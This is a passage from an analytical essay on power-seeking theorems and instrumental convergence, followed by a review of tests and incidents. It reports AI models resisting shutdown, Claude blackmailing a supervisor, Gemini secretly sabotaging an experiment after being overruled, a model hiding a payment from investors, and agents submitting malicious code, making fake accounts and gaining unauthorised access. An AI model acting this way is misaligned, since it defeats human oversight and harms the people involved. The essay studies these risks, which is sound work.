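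The full model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, each of which has a network with 4.8 million weights. It predicted choices better than a baseline that gave every outcome the same probability. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one round of training, it also predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so order had a small effect. The study used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single run for each sequence of training.

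Evidence like this could replace counting all goals equally. Someone who drew goals at random would have no reason to expect an agent trained on red crosses to prefer a blue cross to a blue ring, but the agents' training made that preference predictable. But the mazes had no off switch and gave the agents no way to gain power, so the study can't show whether training favours goals that lead agents to avoid shutdown or seek power.

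What training produces depends on the training method as well as the features of the goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the usual objective, maximising average reward over many environments, with minimising the largest expected regret in any environment. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. If the coin is at the end in 99 of 100 levels, an agent that always runs to the end gets 99 per cent of the maximum average reward. In the remaining level it misses the coin, so its regret there is as large as possible.

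The paper proves that an agent can learn a mistaken goal while coming close to the best average performance, but not while coming close to the smallest worst-case regret. In its grid-world experiments, training for low regret was more robust than the standard method, though it didn't always find the ideal policy. A count of the goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training wouldn't reflect this difference, because it doesn't include how the training method treats rare failures.

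Nobody has yet fitted a model to large language models that is as complete as the one for the maze agents. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework for measuring the pressures in training could supply part of what is needed. But such measurements would settle less for a system that already plans far ahead and understands that it is in training. Almost any long-term goal gives such a system the same reason to behave well until deployment, so rewards for good behaviour can't distinguish between those goals. *The behavioral selection model* still predicts that the system would seek long-term power, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. That prediction doesn't require all such goals to be equally likely, but it does require training to have produced a system with long-term goals.

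## From an incentive to a prediction that AI will take power

Even if training produced a system with long-term goals and an incentive to gain power, predicting that it will take power from people would require several further steps. Writers on AI risk have often cited the theorems at this point in the argument.

### How reports on AI risk cite the theorems

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers from AI, cites the theorems on optimal policies and the paper on retargetability to support its claim that power-seeking has a "statistical tendency" to be optimal across many possible objectives. The survey then warns that systems with better planning could pose severe risks and resist attempts to control them. The claim about optimality is close to what Turner and colleagues proved. But readers could take "statistical" to mean that someone sampled AI systems and found that most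 seek power, when the papers count reward functions.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes the theorems more exactly, noting that the earlier result is about Markov decision processes and the later one extends it to some suboptimal agents. It concludes from this that the formal and theoretical case for power-seeking is "relatively strong" for sufficiently capable and goal-directed AI systems. It rates the empirical evidence as "currently weak", because as of October 2023 there were no convincing examples of real-world AI systems seeking power in this way.

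Whether the theorems justify the phrase "relatively strong" depends on what "power-seeking" means. In the theorems, an agent can seek power just by keeping its options open, but most readers of a report on existential risk will take the term to mean gaining control over people.

Turner and colleagues contributed to this ambiguity. They wrote that they made "no claims about when large-scale AI power-seeking behavior could become plausible", but in the same paper they move from avoiding shutdown to the conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents gather resources at everyone else's expense. A case for existential risk needs this step, but Thorstad points out that they offer no extended argument for it.

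### From useful to catastrophic

The case that AI will take power is usually some version of Joe Carlsmith's in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will be possible to build powerful AI agents, that people will have strong incentives to do so, and that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. He argues that some of the misaligned agents will then seek power over people and eventually disempower humanity, which would be a catastrophe. His argument relies on the hypothesis that, in sufficiently advanced agents, misaligned behaviour in general is closely connected to misaligned power-seeking in particular.

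Instrumental convergence is supposed to explain the connection. Thorstad adds a third claim to the two that Bostrom's formulation conflates:

1. **Goal realisation:** certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
2. **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** a wide range of agents are likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

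Carlsmith's argument depends on the third claim. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes, but wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare also matter. Far fewer people want to rule the world than want a salary, partly because most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin criticises even goal realisation in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He reconstructs Bostrom's argument as follows. An agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, so almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire them. Sharadin replies that this argument requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the leading kinds of account in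 philosophy supports the conclusion. Even if the argument worked, it would show only that the agent has *a* reason to acquire resources, which other reasons could outweigh.

The theorems avoid both problems because they count the reward functions for which an action is best overall. A reward function can include fairness or a dislike of robbery, and the optimal policy already takes every drawback into account. If an agent's goal were drawn at random from an orbit and it acted optimally, the theorems would therefore establish goal pursuit for avoiding shutdown and, where their conditions hold, for keeping options open. Thorstad also puts the theorems at the level of goal pursuit, but only for these aims and not for power in the ordinary sense. The theorems don't establish how far an agent would go, since a robot could avoid shutdown either by leaving the room before anyone reaches the switch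 or by taking over the building.

### Thorstad's five challenges

In 2024 Thorstad raised five challenges to using the theorems as evidence of existential risk. One of them, *premise shifting*, is the gap just described. The theorems establish claims about shutdown or options, but the argument for existential risk depends on a claim about disempowering humanity.

The *wise fool problem* is that the argument assumes agents are clever enough to defeat humanity but models them with simple forms of reinforcement learning, which can't represent the reasons they might have for accepting shutdown. This challenge seems weaker than the others, because an optimal policy is only a list of what the agent does in each state, and the agent could use any amount of reflection to choose those actions.

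The *amorality* objection is that the models leave out moral understanding and moral motivation. Language models already reproduce many human moral judgements, so Thorstad thinks we can't assume without argument that a superintelligent system would not understand why disempowering people is wrong, or would understand and not care.

*Threat durability* is the question of whether an easy technical fix would remove the danger. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. Suppose that Dreamland has 98 states where the agent can stay for good, and the world outside has two. With uniform rewards and γ near 1, entering Dreamland is optimal for 98 per cent of reward functions. Either this gives designers an easy way to retire a dangerous system, or it fails because a sophisticated agent would regard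 Dreamland's states as much the same. In the second case, the number of states is little help in predicting what the agent will do, and that applies to the original shutdown state as well.

Turner had already accepted that the count depends on which differences a system represents, so he could say that few real systems would distinguish 98 ways of counting sheep. This reasonable answer explains why nobody should expect Dreamland to stop an agent that wants paperclips, but it relies on a judgement about which goals are likely, which the theorems don't provide.

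### Designer neutrality

The remaining challenge, *designer neutrality*, is that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build AI systems. Thorstad argues that the theorems therefore don't address the right question, which is what will happen given the choices designers will actually make. A count over all reshuffled rewards describes what might happen if nobody exercised any judgement, and at most shows that designers should exercise some.

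Thorstad considers two readings of the claim that most reward functions favour staying switched on, to see where the assumption enters. The first reading takes the claim to be about how one agent will behave. But an agent acts on the goal it has, so reshuffled versions of that goal don't affect its decision. Its calculation already accounts for any uncertainty it has about its own rewards.

The other reading is that the agent could easily have had a different goal. An agent that accepts shutdown would then do so by luck, and most agents trained with slight variations would resist. This reading does bear on risk, but it requires that small changes in design or training could swap the values the agent assigns to very different outcomes. The theorems can't show this because they don't model training.

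Thorstad imagines a person who meets an old lady at a crossing and can help, rob, blackmail or murder her. The person values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Three-quarters of the 24 ways to assign these values to the four outcomes make a crime the best choice, and with 99 possible crimes the share would be 99 per cent. But the number of possible crimes never put the person at much risk of becoming a criminal, because their upbringing didn't assign values to outcomes at random. Thorstad expects that an AI system with a reasonable, if imperfect, capacity to learn values wouldn't acquire them at random either.

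One reply is that designers may try to instil good goals and fail. Thorstad accepts that this is possible but says it must be argued for. Some support for it comes from outside the theorems, in cases where agents learned the wrong goal or exploited a badly specified reward. Thorstad answers that these cases mostly involve very simple systems. When told to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to give every living person tumours to speed up research.

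A model's answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how it will act, though. In the experiments on o3 described earlier, a late version of the model usually broke its promise to a supervisor when it believed its grader rewarded finishing the job, even though it presumably understood what a promise was. Breaking a promise about an editing tool is also far less serious than disempowering humanity, so this evidence doesn't supply the missing argument either. Designer neutrality is a sound objection to using the count as a forecast, but it gives no reason to think designers will succeed.

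### Goals about whole histories

The theorems define goals as rewards for states, so an agent can value having kept a promise, or having entered a room by a particular door, only if the modeller includes that history in the state.

A goal can also be about the whole course of events, including the agent's own choices. *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, proves that if every possible future includes a record of what the agent chose, then infinitely many goals make any given act the single best one. The proof uses a goal that assigns a value of 1 to every future in which the agent performs the act and 0 to every other future. An agent with this goal performs the act no matter what else it loses.

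Any behaviour is optimal for some goal. A machine that twitches forever, obeys every order or switches itself off behaves optimally for the goal of doing exactly that. So saying that an AI system will act as if it were maximising something predicts nothing until we know what kind of thing it maximises.

Drawing such goals at random doesn't by itself restore the prediction. As with the sales chatbot described earlier, if every sequence of choices is a separate outcome, each first move leads to the same number of outcomes. Shutdown can change this. Suppose a machine makes ten choices between left and right, but going left first switches it off. Only one sequence then begins with left, while 512 begin with right. If each sequence has its own random value, going right is best with probability 512/513. But that figure treats everything that happens in the world after shutdown as a single outcome.

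Power-seeking is easier to predict when goals have a simpler structure. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible by the end of the century doesn't care how they are made, so it will favor whatever produces more of them. Many of the goals that companies give AI agents are partly like this, because a customer wants the software finished or the shipment delivered, but these goals usually also limit how the agent may achieve them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* notes that objectives can themselves encode which kinds of power-seeking are acceptable.

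Tarsney considers an agent that dislikes seeking power. If such agents are possible, nobody can be certain that an unknown agent will take a more powerful position when it can. But somebody who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it. Tarsney suggests that the two possibilities may cancel out, leaving a general tendency towards power. They wouldn't cancel out for a system whose developers had trained it to dislike power.

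### Gallow's random desires

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires would be a random sample of all possible desires, and asks what follows if the agent is rational. In the model, each possible future has a random value. These values are independent of one another and have the same mean, and each is as likely to be a given amount above that mean as below it. The agent rates each act by its expected utility.

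Under these assumptions, given any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. No act can therefore have more than a 50 per cent chance of being the best available. Each act also has a minimum chance of being the best, which Gallow calculates as 25 per cent if there are three acts and 12.5 per cent if there are four. Gallow finds three biases within these limits.

The agent leans towards acts that *leave less to chance*. If the values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then the agent's rating of an act has a standard deviation of

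σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where the p's are the probabilities of the futures that might follow the act. An act with one certain result has the full spread, σ. An act with four equally likely results has half of it, because good and bad results average out. Such an act is rarely the worst choice, but also rarely the best. The effect is modest: in Gallow's illustration, three acts have chances of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent, compared with 33 per cent each if there were no bias.

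The agent also tends to *preserve its desires*. Suppose that after a change of desires it would certainly choose *a*, while with its present desires it could choose either *a* or *b*. Keeping its desires lets it get whichever of the two it now prefers, while changing them leaves it with *a*. Gallow puts the chance of keeping them at over 50 per cent. If all the values come from the same distribution, the chance is two-thirds, for the same reason that waiting beat the candy. The calculation assumes that the agent judges its future choices by the desires it has now. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes the general principle, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

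The last bias is towards *having more choices later*, and it can be large. Suppose the agent sees one prize a day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten equally uncertain prizes, it has a 90 per cent chance of waiting on the first day.

Gallow doubts that these biases amount to a drive for power or survival. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Roulette leads to more possible later choices, so an agent with random desires will probably play, even though it might die. It is also unclear whether killing everyone would leave less to chance, since the human response would be hard to predict, or give the agent more choices, since other people tend to force decisions on an agent. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best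 weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

### The objection to Gallow's definition

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow (2023) counts an act as convergent if the agent's probability of choosing it from n acts is above 1/n, the probability expected by chance. For decisions that unfold over time, Gallow treats a whole plan as one act and shows that any two plans are equally likely to be preferred. When Gallow posted a draft online, a commenter objected that this compares the wrong things, because the thesis is that most of the best plans begin in the same way, for example by improving one's technology, and not that any particular plan is likely.

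The prizes show that the commenter is right about the distinction. Any two of the ten plans are equally likely to be preferred, but nine of the ten begin by waiting. Gallow's third bias already allows for this, so the disagreement is mostly about technology and resources. Gallow replied that the agent would lean towards plans for gaining power because there are more of them, but away from them because they are less predictable. Gallow had no idea which effect would be stronger.

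The answer depends on whether similar futures have similar values. Suppose a machine has ten steps in which to turn a dial that starts at 0. It must either turn the dial by 1 at every step, or spend the first step fitting a gear and then turn the dial by 20 at each of the other nine, choosing the direction each time. Without the gear it can finish at 11 positions, between −10 and 10, and with the gear it can finish at 10 positions, spread from −180 to 180.

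If each position has its own unrelated random value, as in Gallow's model, the probability that the gear is worth fitting is 10/21, or 48 per cent. If the machine instead wants the dial as close as possible to a target that is equally likely to be anywhere from −200 to 200, fitting the gear is the better choice for 92.5 per cent of targets. The gear provides greater reach but no extra outcomes, and reach is useful only to an agent that values nearby outcomes similarly.

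Several commenters on the draft argued more generally that an agent should assign related values to futures that have much in common. An agent that wants paperclips and can make them only while it is alive has no reason to play Russian roulette, because surviving a round gives it nothing that the safe option doesn't. Gallow's result is a good reply to people who say they assume nothing about an AI system's goals. It has less force against those who assume ordinary goals about outcomes, which most of Omohundro's and Bostrom's examples involve.

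### Tarsney's three strengths of convergence

Tarsney also works with random goals but assumes less about them. The agent maximises expected utility over a finite set of final outcomes. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must leave a goal exactly as probable as before, no range of goals has zero probability, and the agent is never indifferent to everything. Suppose that such an agent must choose between two positions, and that some measure ranks one of them higher in power. Power in that sense is

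- **weakly convergent** if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower;
- **strictly convergent** if it is always more likely to choose the higher position;
- **absolutely convergent** if it is certain to choose it (with a probability of 1).

"Always" here means for every distribution of goals that meets the conditions. Tarsney then compares positions by the lotteries they offer, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome.

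| The higher position offers | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the lower one offers, and others | Strict |
| Every lottery the lower one offers, with room to shift the probabilities slightly in any direction | Absolute |
| A relabelled copy of the lower one's lotteries, and others | Weak |
| A relabelled copy, with room to shift the probabilities slightly in any direction | Strict |

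The relabelled copies resemble those in Turner and colleagues' theorems. Money or computing power might let an agent shift probabilities, because they make it slightly better at whatever it attempts.

Many pairs of positions don't fit any row of the table, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair and still predict the choices of an agent with unknown goals. The proof uses a choice like the following. A diner will receive one of ten dishes at random and can pick one of two vouchers. The *veto* removes a dish of the diner's choice and leaves the other nine equally likely. The *boost* gives a chosen dish a probability of 3/12 and each of the others 1/12. The vouchers are worth different amounts to different diners:

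| Diner | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Likes nine dishes (1 each) and hates one (0) | 1 | 0.92 |
| Likes one dish (1) and hates nine (0 each) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The first diner wants the veto and the second wants the boost, and reshuffling which dishes they like or hate doesn't change either preference. The goals in the first diner's orbit therefore all favor the veto, while those in the second's all favor the boost. We can't tell which voucher gives a diner more power without knowing whether that diner is easy or hard to please.

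This uncertainty matters less if an agent could gain **absolute power**, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict behaviour best for agents with a real chance of gaining such power. It may predict little in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people fall far short of absolute power and pursuing power takes resources and is risky.

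Even then, the agent compares the attempt with what it could expect otherwise. If success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, an agent that expects 0.9 without taking power should try only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent, while one that expects 0.2 should try at anything above 20 per cent. So a system that finds most futures acceptable is much less dangerous than one that cares about a single rare outcome, even if both would accept absolute power when it carried no risk.

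One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings, so each has absolute power over the order. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't give way.

### Comparing the three conclusions

Gallow and Tarsney reach different results for random goals because they count different things as outcomes. Gallow finds that neither of two acts is more likely to be preferred, while Tarsney finds that the one offering more power often is. In Tarsney's first two rows, the agent can reach the same outcomes from either position. In Gallow's model, every future includes a record of the agent's choices, so the two positions have no outcomes in common, and only the comparison by relabelled copies (the third row) can still apply. That comparison guarantees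 no more than even odds, although the odds are much better in some cases, such as the prizes.

Absolute power runs into the same difficulty, because an agent that has seized power can't bring about a future in which it never did. Tarsney acknowledges that absolute power is arguably impossible if outcomes are fine-grained enough, but treats it as an idealisation that near-absolute power can approximate. The approximation works for an agent that cares about results, but not for one that cares a great deal about how it behaved, since no amount of power would give that agent the future it wants.

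Gallow also objects that the claim becomes trivial if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, because birthday candles are useful in that sense too if getting them requires no sacrifice. Tarsney replies that the simple results are still informative, since an agent may give something up or take a risk to reach a more powerful position. This answers the triviality objection, but how much an agent would give up or risk depends on its goals and alternatives.

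Thorstad and Tarsney differ mainly over how much an argument for risk has to prove. Thorstad asks for good reason to believe that a wide range of agents would disempower humanity, and finds none in the theorems. Tarsney writes that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. If AI systems tend to seek power by default, and developers can't be very confident before deployment that they have removed the tendency, the risk may be serious even if it isn't likely. But the 50 per cent is an example of a worrying probability rather than an estimate, since Tarsney doesn't claim that real systems will have anything like random goals and isn't sure whether alignment will prove difficult.

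All three agree on the main point. An agent with random goals tends to keep its options open in some kinds of choice, but this tendency alone doesn't justify a forecast that AI will take power from humanity. Such a forecast also needs evidence about a particular system's goals, its chances of gaining near-absolute power, and the outcome it could expect if it didn't try.

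## What tests of trained systems show

Since 2024, researchers have begun to collect evidence about how AI agents act when someone is about to shut them down or when something blocks their goal. Most of this evidence fits the informal idea of instrumental convergence at least as well as it fits the theorems, and much of it has simpler explanations than either.

### Telling the explanations apart

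The informal thesis predicts that a system will resist when shutdown would interfere with its task, as it would for Omohundro's chess robot. If the theorems carried over to trained systems, they would also predict that most goals in an orbit lead to resistance, and that this majority grows with the number of outcomes shutdown rules out. To test this, engineers would have to train many copies of a system on reshuffled rewards and vary that number. Repeated resistance from one model during one task is evidence about only one goal.

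*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 benchmark paper, compares language models trained by reinforcement learning with other language models. It tests a cruder claim than the theorems make, that reinforcement learning encourages instrumental behaviour in general. A difference between the two groups could also come from ability, because reinforcement learning tends to make models better at long tasks.

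A model may also resist shutdown for reasons that have little to do with instrumental convergence. Each possible cause suggests a different experiment:

| Possible cause | What should change the behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model pursues a goal | Whether shutdown gets in the way of the goal |
| It imitates human writing about AI | Which stories its training text contains |
| Training rewarded similar actions | Which actions earn reward |
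| Its instructions are unclear | Clearer wording |

### Small environments

In a small Markov decision process, a program can compute the optimal policy and compare it with the intermediate policies it produces along the way. One method, policy iteration, starts with any policy and calculates each state's value under that policy. It then switches to the actions that look best by those values, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

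One experimenter ran this method on environments where a few states have a great many exits and most have few, as a rough model of a world in which a few positions bring most of the wealth or influence. The experimenter measured power-seeking as the correlation between a state's number of exits and its value. Across five runs, this correlation was often higher partway through than at the end.

A likely reason is that a room with many doors looks promising before the algorithm has worked out where they lead. The best of nine random rewards between 0 and 1 averages 0.9, while a single one averages 0.5. An agent that looks one step ahead will therefore usually prefer a room with nine doors to a room with one, even if the single door leads to the best place.

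If this pattern is common, theorems about optimal policies may understate how much power an imperfect agent seeks, as in Filan's example of the digits of pi. But the experimenter expected the effect to weaken if states with many exits are hard to reach, or if rewards are so plentiful that an agent hardly needs options. Policy iteration also starts with full knowledge of the environment, so it only loosely resembles neural network training.

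Researchers working with Ngo asked how to tell whether a policy pursues a goal at all. Every policy is optimal for some reward function, so they compared two ways of producing one:

coherence of π = (probability of getting π by drawing a random reward function and solving for an optimal policy) / (probability of getting π by picking every action at random)

The first probability is hard to compute, so they trained a classifier to predict which method had produced a given policy. If the classifier assigns the first method a probability of p, the policy's coherence is p/(1−p), so a p of 0.9 gives a coherence of 9.

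In one experiment, researchers generated 10,000 environments with ten states and four actions each, then computed optimal policies for half of them and assigned random policies to the rest. The number of states in which a policy stayed put was the best predictor of whether it was optimal or random. A random policy stays put in at least a quarter of states on average, because one of the four actions always keeps it in place, while an optimal policy stays only where moving wouldn't bring more reward. The number of exits along the policy's route was the next best predictor.

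This agrees with Turner and colleagues' corollary that far-sighted optimal agents tend not to settle in a state chosen in advance. But the classifier learned from computed solutions, so the result is little evidence of what training produces. *Measuring coherence and goal-directedness in RL policies* extends the method to OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard reinforcement learning environments. Its classifiers agreed with the researchers' intuitions about which test policies were coherent.

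A commenter on the earlier work suggested a simpler check. If a policy moves from A to B when it could stay at A, and from B to A when it could stay at B, no distant goal can explain both moves. Omohundro's example of a traveller who drives in circles between three cities fails the same check.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested trained agents with a kind of off switch. In their experiments, as described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026), an agent moves around a grid collecting coins and can press a button that postpones the end of the game. For example, the game might last two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, and the agent might need the extra time to collect every coin. Ordinary reinforcement learning often produces an agent that presses the button in such a game.

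Cullen and colleagues designed a different training reward to make agents indifferent to the length of the game. They measured the result with

neutrality = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where the p's are the probabilities that the agent brings about each possible length. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90 per cent of the time. The trained agents came close to the maximum, and they also collected nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had chosen. Thorstad objects that such an agent will play the short game half the time even if the long one offers far more coins.

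More time lets the ordinary agent collect more coins, so the informal thesis explains its behaviour without counting how many goals would favour it. The indifferent agents show that designers can train this tendency away, at least on a small grid.

### Language models and the off switch

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether language models let themselves be shut down. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, each of which the models had to request with a command. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would switch it off. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

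Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when it was also told that shutdown mattered more than the current task, but in only 2 per cent when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

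In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the company's interpretability team describes a similar test of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to submit all its answers at the end, so an early shutdown would cost it the whole task. The team counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, even if the model only tried to submit its answers early. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs:

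| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Instruction to comply with shutdown | 84% |
| Clear priority for shutdown, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No instruction in advance, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The clearer instructions also produced full compliance in o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, over 500 runs. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be up to about 0.3 per cent. Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well, which the Google DeepMind team confirmed in its version of the test.

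Gemini's written reasoning suggests that the unusual situation confused it. It raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in a third of the failures without advance instructions, and in 89 per cent of the failures that occurred despite an instruction to comply. One commenter doubted that this instruction was unclear, since a person who had agreed to give up their pen during a quiz wouldn't hide it. The researchers thought an escape room was a better comparison. If a voice there announces that taking the key will end the game, players may reasonably suspect that the announcement is part of the game.

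The last row of the table bears most directly on the theorems. All three models complied with the instruction to shut down once they had submitted their answers, much as LeCun expected of a robot that had delivered its coffee. An agent with a goal drawn at random from an orbit would usually still resist, because staying on would leave it more possible outcomes. So would an agent that valued survival or power for its own sake, a possibility Turner has raised. However, the models had no other task left, so obedience would also explain the result.

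The team concluded that the test provides little evidence of a drive to survive. One of Palisade's researchers agreed that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete the task. A critic replied in the comments that instrumental convergence requires only such a drive. Even if a model receives a new goal in every session, it can work out each time that staying on would help it achieve that goal.

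One of the Google DeepMind researchers called this "narrow" instrumental convergence and distinguished it from a general tendency to self-preservation that training might leave in a model. The researcher was much less worried about the narrow kind, because people who can set a model's goal in words can also tell it that allowing shutdown takes priority over the goal. The critic thought that as models became better at reasoning about distant consequences, the narrow kind would lead to much the same risks.

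Turner and Tadepalli's theorem could in principle apply here if the prompt is treated as the setting. But people don't choose prompts at random, and a sentence giving shutdown priority selects behaviour that might be rare across all possible prompts.

Reasoning models may also finish the maths problems because finishing earned reward in training, and they may act as though a hidden grader will still score the run. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 sided more with the grader, which makes this explanation more plausible. But neither shutdown study varied the models' training, so neither can show whether the models were pursuing a goal or following a reinforced habit of finishing tasks.

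Thorstad adds that the maths task involved no significant harm, that it was only one task, and that the resistance came largely from Grok 4. The last point is true only of runs that included an instruction to comply. Without that instruction, all three of the most capable models nearly always resisted.

A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which doesn't count goals, comes closer to describing these experiments. It concerns an agent that can prevent someone from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, it will reliably prevent the button from being pressed, provided that several conditions hold. One is that the agent has no objection to the act of tampering with the button.

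Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change what an agent prefers. For example, Thorstad's dog would rather eat whatever it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when asked. A request also suggests that carrying on might do harm, which would matter to an agent that cares about the consequences. This account fits the behaviour of o3 and GPT-5, since a plain instruction nearly eliminated their resistance, but it fits Grok 4's behaviour less well.

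### Blackmail, sabotage and stories about AI

In another test from 2025, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Confusion about instructions is a less plausible explanation here than in the maths test, because blackmail isn't a way of solving an assigned problem.

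Anthropic favours an explanation based on imitation. It believes the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) discusses a related idea, that Claude is something like a character in an AI-generated story. A planned shutdown and a compromising secret would fit such a story well.

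The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have stopped blackmailing people in these tests, after changes to their training data and methods. The imitation explanation would predict this, but training against blackmail could suppress it whatever its source. Imitation and goal pursuit may also overlap, because the text a model learns from can include the argument that staying switched on helps with most goals.

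Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for other failures in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, a model works as a research agent on a fictional AI project. It has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's internal representations of introspection, and the project lead has overruled the objection. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and concealed the interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference once. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs, though many blocked or changed the experiment openly.

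Much of the motive may have come from the prompt, which described Gemini as the project's informal technical lead and included messages, supposedly written by Gemini, that made the objection. Without those details, the behavior might look like a tendency to protect AI systems from modification, related to the goal preservation on Bostrom's list of convergent values.

In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It concealed its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. That difference is too small to show whether suspicion of a test affected the sabotage. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that produced striking failures, and they adjusted this one mainly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warn against using the results to rank models.

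In another of their scenarios, a founder closing a start-up asks a model for help with company files and messages to investors. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 didn't mention a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder when replying to an investor, then removed the payment from a company file when the founder asked. In another run, it disobeyed the founder's orders and warned the investors. A general tendency to gain power doesn't explain either result well, because the model went along with a harmful request in the first run and opposed its user without any obvious benefit to itself in the second.

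The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) asks what such constructed scenarios can prove. Its example is a test in which Claude kept raising the alarm about a safety problem after a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop. Such a scenario can show that a model is capable of a behaviour, but not how often the circumstances that produce it will arise.

### Incidents on the live internet

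Some real incidents partly avoid this problem because nobody designed the situation to reveal a motive. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered one in its own cybersecurity tests. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

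AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. AISI found no real-world harm. Lynch and colleagues mention a similar case outside testing, in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

Both agents tried to influence a person to complete a narrow task, much as the informal thesis would predict. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the Mythos 5 incident and three others partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, and also to failures of operational security. Earlier training could also have contributed if it rewarded the models for persistence in similar exercises.

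Instructions played a part in some cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare, but only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to need a second review.

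In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described episodes in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data, and got around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than in the earlier incidents.

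Three of the four kinds of behaviour gave Claude more access, which would help with many tasks. But none of the four consists of avoiding shutdown or storing up access for later use, which one might expect from an agent with a long-term goal. They look more like persistence with the task at hand. They also don't test the theorems' count, because nobody varied Claude's goals or the number of outcomes open to it.

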